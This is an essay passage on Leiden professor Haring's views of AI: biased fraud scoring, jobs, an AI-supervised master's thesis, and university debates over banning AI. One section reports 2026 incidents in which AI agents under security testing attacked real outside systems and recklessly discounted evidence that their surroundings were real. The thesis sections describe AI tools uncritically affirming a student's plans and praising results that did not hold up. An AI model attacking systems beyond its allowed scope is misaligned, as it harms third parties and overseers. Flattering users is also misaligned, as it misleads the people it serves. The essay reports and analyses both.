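The claim about human choices is the most substantial of the three. Haring told Leiden University that the downsides of AI often lie less in the technology than in its users' decisions. His main example was the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large sums back. The authority had used a program to select applications for checking, and nationality was one of the factors that raised an applicant's risk score. Haring told TNO that if you feed nationalities into a system, you can bet it will find a relationship between them and whatever you are looking for, so you should leave them out. He held both the programmers and the people who select the data responsible.

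Leaving them out may not be enough. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 families each make mistakes on 5 per cent of their forms, and that inspectors check 400 families in one group and 100 in the other. They will find about 20 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. A program that learns from these records will treat the first group as four times as risky, although the two are equally careful. If the groups live in different districts, the program can learn nearly the same pattern from postcodes without being given anyone's nationality. An authority that keeps no record of nationality will also find it harder to check afterwards whether one group is suffering more. This is consistent with Haring's view, since people decide whom to inspect and which records to trust, but the harmful choice can be much harder to see than a column marked "nationality".

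Elsewhere he is harder on users. When Witte told him about a cooking app in New Zealand that had recommended a recipe for chlorine gas, he burst out laughing. He said this showed the limits of AI, but also the stupidity of people who stop thinking, like drivers who follow their navigation system into a canal. He added that you would not take such advice from a neighbour, and that "the final responsibility lies with us". Users' own judgement can catch an obvious mistake, but it is much less help when they consult a system because it knows more than they do.

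Haring does find some things alarming. He told Witte that a few large corporations were gaining too much power through AI, that monopolies should be broken up or prohibited, and that Europe should keep its strict rules and start its own AI projects. These are matters for governments, and individual users can do little about them, however critically they think. This concern fits badly with the cheerful title, which may be why he presents it as a problem of power and not of AI.

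Haring thinks scientists and engineers learn too little about the consequences of their work, so his practical answer is partly to teach the people who will build these systems. He first taught AI and Ethics at Leiden in January 2023. LIACS has listed the course under his name every year since, for students of computer science and AI among others.

### When nobody chose the harm

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company got into real outside systems during security tests. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated one case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), and Anthropic examined incidents with its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Here too, people had decided to test how well the agents could hack, but nobody had decided that they should attack those outside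 systems. In Anthropic's cases, a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, but Anthropic judged that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Companies chose to train and test such agents, which makes them responsible, as Haring would presumably agree. But every accident with technology comes from human choices in that sense, so the fact that humans made these choices is not reassuring. Haring's account of evolution is a better guide to these cases than his account of the tax authority, because it explains how a procedure can produce behaviour that nobody intended.

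Pim Haselager, a Dutch professor of AI, fears people more than machines because he does not expect machines to have genuine understanding, sentience or general intelligence any time soon, he explained in Vox's *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children with a chainsaw*. His reassurance about machines therefore depends on that forecast being right. Hawking, Russell and others made a similar distinction in their 2014 warning, writing that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. The philosopher Lode Lauwaert used the passage as an epigraph for a 2025 book from Uitgeverij Prometheus, which has one long chapter on the concentration of power and another on superintelligence. Haring has spoken about the concentration of power but apparently not about superintelligence.

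In October 2026, the Dutch magazine HP/De Tijd reported in *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* that warnings of human extinction were growing louder, and asked the technology experts Felienne Hermans and Bert Hubert whether the warnings were realistic. Haring does not appear to have taken a public position on extinction, on losing control of AI or on the incidents of 2026. The publisher's description of his children's book, on BookBeat, raises the questions of how it would feel if devices were smarter than people and whether they would be really smart or only "fake smart", but does not answer them.

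## Handing thinking tasks to machines: work, teaching and the AI-supervised thesis

Haring expects machines to take over many thinking tasks, but he does not expect people to run out of work. He told Witte in 2023 that there is no fixed amount of work in the world. Excavators put diggers out of work, but faster digging meant builders needed more carpenters, and many diggers became carpenters. New kinds of jobs also appear, such as his examples of "clean-up coaches" and people who earn a living by playing video games while others watch.

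### Excavators and carpenters

Economists call the belief he was attacking the lump-of-labour fallacy. It is the assumption that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work done by machines leaves less for people. Those who assume this overlook how people respond when something becomes cheaper.

Suppose, for example, that a house takes 10 days of digging and 20 days of carpentry, and a town builds 100 houses a year, which takes 3,000 days of work. An excavator cuts the digging to one day, so a house takes 21 days. If lower prices push orders up to 143 houses, the town again needs about 3,000 days of work, nearly all of it carpentry. If orders only reach 120, it needs 2,520 days, and the other 480 days of work have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from making whatever people buy with the money they saved.

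So the amount of work is not fixed, but this does not guarantee there will be enough of it, or that the same people will get it on the same terms. A 55-year-old digger may not manage to learn carpentry, and a novice carpenter may earn less than an experienced digger. The excavator also could not do carpentry, whereas AI can take over several kinds of thinking at once, including some that a displaced worker might have moved into. Even if there is always something else to do, as Haring says, a person may not be the cheapest way to get it done.

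Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for such effects in American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since generative AI spread. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and total employment continued to grow. Other causes may have contributed, including the end of a hiring boom in technology, although the economists tried to allow for problems at particular firms. Their results fit Haring's claim about the total. They fit the story about the diggers less well, because anyone who changes trade has to start as a beginner, and beginners were losing out.

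Haring himself worried about the terms of work. He told Witte that some companies had begun to pay staff per productive minute, using a smartwatch that stops the pay during lunch and toilet breaks. An ice cream maker could likewise use a forecast to call people in minutes before a rush. At €15 an hour, somebody who is present for eight hours but counts as productive for six would earn €90 instead of €120. The hourly rate and the number of jobs would stay the same, so people debating whether AI destroys jobs could overlook this loss. Haring called such practices distressing, and they seem a more immediate problem than a world without work.

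### A professor hands over his own task

He also told Witte that people should reconsider every thinking task and ask whether a machine might do it better. In spring 2025 he tried this with one of his own, supervising a master's thesis.

Alicia Cai, a Media Technology student, had bitten her nails for as long as she could remember and wanted to turn the habit into research. *Supervised by the Machine* (Cai, 2025) describes how she first proposed a wearable device, discovered that MIT researchers had already built something similar, and spent the next two weeks producing ten new ideas with ChatGPT. Haring began to doubt what he was adding as a supervisor. He listed a supervisor's tasks, thought AI could do a good part of them, and suggested that she hand them all over to AI.

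The Board of Examiners approved the experiment in advance, according to Leiden University's *Experiment*. Haring says he supervised only the first two weeks, but Cai's thesis suggests a somewhat larger role. She and Haring settled the research question and a general framework over several meetings, and he stopped guiding the content on 13 April. After that she relied on ChatGPT and Claude until her defence.

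The experiment had safeguards. Cai kept a logbook in a shared folder so that Haring could follow her progress and step in if something went seriously wrong, and either of them could stop the experiment. They used WhatsApp only for administrative matters. Once a week Haring treated her to lunch with a fellow student or a lecturer, because many people find writing a thesis lonely.

### Detecting bitten nails

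Cai had no experience with deep learning, and her technical task was to build a program that recognises bitten nails in photographs. She deliberately chose a subject with little material available online. The AI supported two approaches but did not work out which was feasible in the time she had, so she tried both.

The first was image segmentation, the subject of Haring's doctoral research. A neural network traced parts of the nail, and a set of rules was meant to decide from their shape whether somebody had bitten it. On a scale from 0 (no overlap with the correct area) to 1 (an exact match), one network scored about 0.86. The AI was very positive about the early results. Cai then tested the network on photographs from a different collection, without any prompting from the AI, and the score dropped to about 0.30. Haring's own method had a similar limit in the 1990s, so he might well have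 warned her.

She moved on to a network that sorts whole photographs into "bitten" and "not bitten". She collected 367 photographs, labelled them herself and held some back for testing. The best run was 89.7 per cent accurate. Her percentages work out to 61 correct answers out of 68, with 28 of 33 bitten nails found and 2 false alarms. An earlier version had got 54 right, so the improvement amounted to seven photographs. She had also picked the best settings by their scores on these same photographs, which inflates the result, and she could not always repeat it. Cai pointed out these weaknesses herself and called the figures indicative, but she had started from nothing and made a program that worked.

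### Where student and professor agree

Cai and Haring both thought that AI was good at technical help and at improving Cai's English, and both valued its availability day and night. Haring added that it is never grumpy and has no hidden agenda. It was also good at finding recent papers on a narrow subject. It did worse when Cai asked Claude to write a complete literature review. Claude reported gathering 394 sources, and the review cited one academic's personal website seven times.

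Cai's planning with Claude failed. She agreed to report every Tuesday but gave up after a few weeks. The logbook kept her going because she knew that Haring was reading it, although she updated it only about once a fortnight. The thesis therefore had somewhat more human supervision than the headlines suggested.

The AI's most serious weakness was that it hardly ever questioned Cai's plans, although it corrected factual mistakes. She had two AI models sort 262 exchanges about programming by the kind of help she received. Depending on the model, 72 to 80 per cent were direct solutions and the rest explained something or taught a skill. Less than 3 per cent gave guidance on the direction of the research. The models agreed on 86 per cent of the exchanges, but about 63 per cent agreement would be expected by chance because both put most exchanges in the same category. The proportions also partly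 reflect what she asked for, since a student who pastes in an error message usually wants it fixed. The nail-tracing network is better evidence that the AI was uncritical, because the AI praised something that a critical supervisor would have tested.

Haring wrote "That's a serious drawback!" in the margin. He blamed the affirming tone of most commercial tools as well as superficial knowledge. Cai traced that tone to training, in which people rate a model's answers and tend to prefer those that agree with them. Knowledge should become less superficial as models improve, but even a very knowledgeable model could keep agreeing with users unless developers train it not to. Both noted that a student can ask AI to play the critic, but it takes discipline to keep inviting objections to one's own plan.

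Haring and Cai seem to differ on emotional support, though more about who should provide it to students than about how well AI does so. Haring told Leiden University that people should continue to provide it. Cai rated the AI's support as moderately effective, calling it "mediocre" but consistent, and thought that a good supervisor who cares would do better. By September, Haring was also writing that AI did this reasonably well, perhaps better than expected.

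The evidence on this point is thin. Cai used the two models to analyse 473 emotional exchanges with ChatGPT. They detected validation in more than 90 per cent and hope in 64 to 77 per cent. Because she usually turned to ChatGPT when she felt low, she inferred that it had lifted her mood. Haring asked in the margin whether she meant that ChatGPT had provided the hope. The counts do not show whether it did. Cai also told Leiden University that she had sometimes felt isolated, despite the lunches.

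### What a grade of 8.5 proves

Cai received an 8.5 out of 10. Haring had devised the experiment, remained her formal supervisor and assessed the result, so it helped that there was a second assessor and the usual criteria applied. He was not worried that AI had written the thesis for her, because he trusted her and she knew that people would scrutinise it.

One case is enough to show that a student can write a good thesis with almost no human guidance on its content, and to expose particular failures. It cannot show that the AI deserves credit for the grade, because nobody knows what Cai would have written with Haring's help or with no supervisor at all. Suzan Verberne, who chairs the Board of Examiners, said the method requires a high-achieving, very independent student who can think critically. Such a student probably needs a supervisor less than most. Cai was also the only subject of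 the experiment she was judging, and she had a stake in its outcome.

The models she used, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were also far behind the best systems by the end of 2026. A repeat with current models and a few students who are less confident would show whether the criticism has improved, and would take few resources.

### Should universities ban it?

Written reactions to the experiment included "unethical", "irresponsible" and "disgusting", according to Erasmus Magazine, and critics feared that populists would use the experiment as an excuse to cut education budgets. Haring replied that he had never proposed to automate all supervision. He wanted to find out which tasks universities were willing to hand over, and thought it unwise to rely on a commercial product such as ChatGPT in the long run.

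A wider dispute had started before the experiment became news. In *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia*, an open letter of 27 June, Guest, van Rooij, Suarez Estrada and colleagues (2025) asked Dutch universities to ban AI in student assignments as they ban essay mills, and to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. Van Rooij is the cognitive scientist who objects to drawing lessons about human thought from AI. The letter had 2,078 signatures by November 2026. Its central argument is that academic training is meant to prepare students for problems nobody has solved before, rather than to solve problems as quickly as possible, and that students do not learn this by handing in work a machine did. A counter-letter, *Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), followed two weeks later. It agreed that universities should think about their values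 but asked them to keep the technology.

Haring called a ban "completely nonsensical", because students will use AI at home whatever the rules. He had earlier said in Mare that not allowing ChatGPT was very stupid and that students should ask themselves whether they want to learn or to get a high grade. But he also told Erasmus Magazine that students are probably learning less well how to think for themselves. He and the signatories therefore agree about much of the harm but disagree about whether a ban could prevent it.

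Leiden's experience supports Haring on enforcement. In *The fraudster is hiding in your pocket*, Bongers, Boshuizen and van Loosbroek (2026) reported that fraud cases of all kinds in public administration rose from 12 in 2022–2023 to more than 60 in 2024–2025. The chair of its examination board thought much AI use went unnoticed. In political science, examiners could not prove nine of the fifteen cases reported in a year. Verberne's board invalidated one thesis for excessive use of AI, but could not tell what else the student had used it for.

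But a rule can be worth having even if some people break it. Universities forbid essay mills even though they don't catch every customer. One of the open letter's supporters complained in a statement from Radboud University that "we are told that AI is inevitable", and what students do at home does depend partly on what their teachers treat as normal. William Michael Schmidli, a historian at Leiden, has his master's students sign a promise not to use AI. Others change the assignment. *Everything must change because of AI* (van Loosbroek, 2026) describes a round table where a philosophy lecturer said he sets a short, ungraded essay that students must write before they may take the exam. He suspected that only about four in three hundred had used ChatGPT. His figure is a guess, but it makes sense that students cheat less when there is no grade to gain.

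Haring's proposal is less permissive than his language and comes quite close to a temporary ban on AI. He compares AI to the calculator, which children get only after they have learned to do sums. He could imagine making students write by hand, or even in a booth, at the start of a degree and allowing more AI later. In U-Today's *AI for your thesis?*, Maarten Renkema, who studies AI literacy in Twente, also rejects a general ban and says that whether students should use AI depends on the course and its learning objectives.

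The calculator comparison rightly suggests that students should learn a skill before handing it to a machine, but it makes the problem look easier than it is. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide which sum to do, whereas a chatbot can also choose the question, the method and the conclusion. Teachers can check whether a child can multiply before they hand out calculators, but it is much harder to tell when a student has learned enough about thinking to outsource some of it. Haring admitted that he found it hard to define the difference between academic reflection and constructing a logical argument.

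### Better work or better students?

Haring has seen theses improve since ChatGPT arrived, because nearly all students use it. But a student who writes a better thesis has not necessarily learned more. A physics student told Mare about someone who had scored an 8 for programming thanks to ChatGPT. When he had to write code in a laboratory while somebody watched, he realised he couldn't, and he left the degree. Haring expects a thesis defence to expose such cases, and it often should when the supervisor knows the student.

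Three randomized trials reported in 2026 measured the effects of AI tutors more systematically. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. *One Click Away* (Philip Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found only small gains from Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor, which pupils seldom used. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

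Tutoring differs from thesis supervision because a tutor mostly helps with material that somebody already understands, while a supervisor has to judge a plan whose outcome nobody knows. The trials also differ too much in age group, country and software to show why their results diverge. They are still evidence against any general claim that AI helps students learn, and equally against the open letter's unqualified claim that it hinders them. In 2025 Haring imagined a tool made for education that would guide students without spoon-feeding them. Such tutors now exist, and the clearest success came where a teacher led the lessons. The stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained most, which is a reason to be careful about generalising from Cai.

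### What is left for people

Haring would not be surprised if human contact became more important in education than intellectual work. He drew the idea from conversations with family doctors, who diagnose patients, treat or refer them, and listen to them. He said machines may increasingly take over the first two tasks, while listening will remain with people.

Cai's experience partly supports this. She missed the pressure of answering to a person, and AI could not introduce her to other researchers. But she also missed an experienced professor's knowledge and somebody to challenge her assumptions, and Haring considered the lack of criticism the most important drawback. So in this experiment, much of what only a human could supply was intellectual. His forecast may still turn out to be right, but only if AI becomes a better critic.

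He presented the experiment to Leiden's humanities faculty in a keynote at a symposium on 29 January 2026. The talk provoked many questions, according to Leiden University's *What does AI mean for our education?* (2026), and three students on a panel agreed that generative AI was not improving the quality of their education at the time. The faculty's vice-dean, Jeroen Touwen, encouraged lecturers to experiment, but unlike Haring, he said that students should not outsource the thinking process (Leiden University, *Vice Dean Jeroen Touwen on AI and education*, 2026).

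At the symposium Haring suggested that AI could perhaps do most of the reporting in research based on experiments. Leiden University's *Discussing the role of AI in education* (2026) notes that this is harder in the humanities, where writing is sometimes the most important part of the research. A historian may notice a gap in an argument only when trying to write the paragraph that should fill it. Haring accepts that writing forces people to think carefully, but he does not believe it does so equally for everyone. One of his students, who was interested in street litter, learned more from cycling around and photographing it than from writing it up. Writing can also matter in technical research, however. Cai, whose thesis was very technical for a Media Technology project, warned that students who let AI write their literature review may never understand their field.
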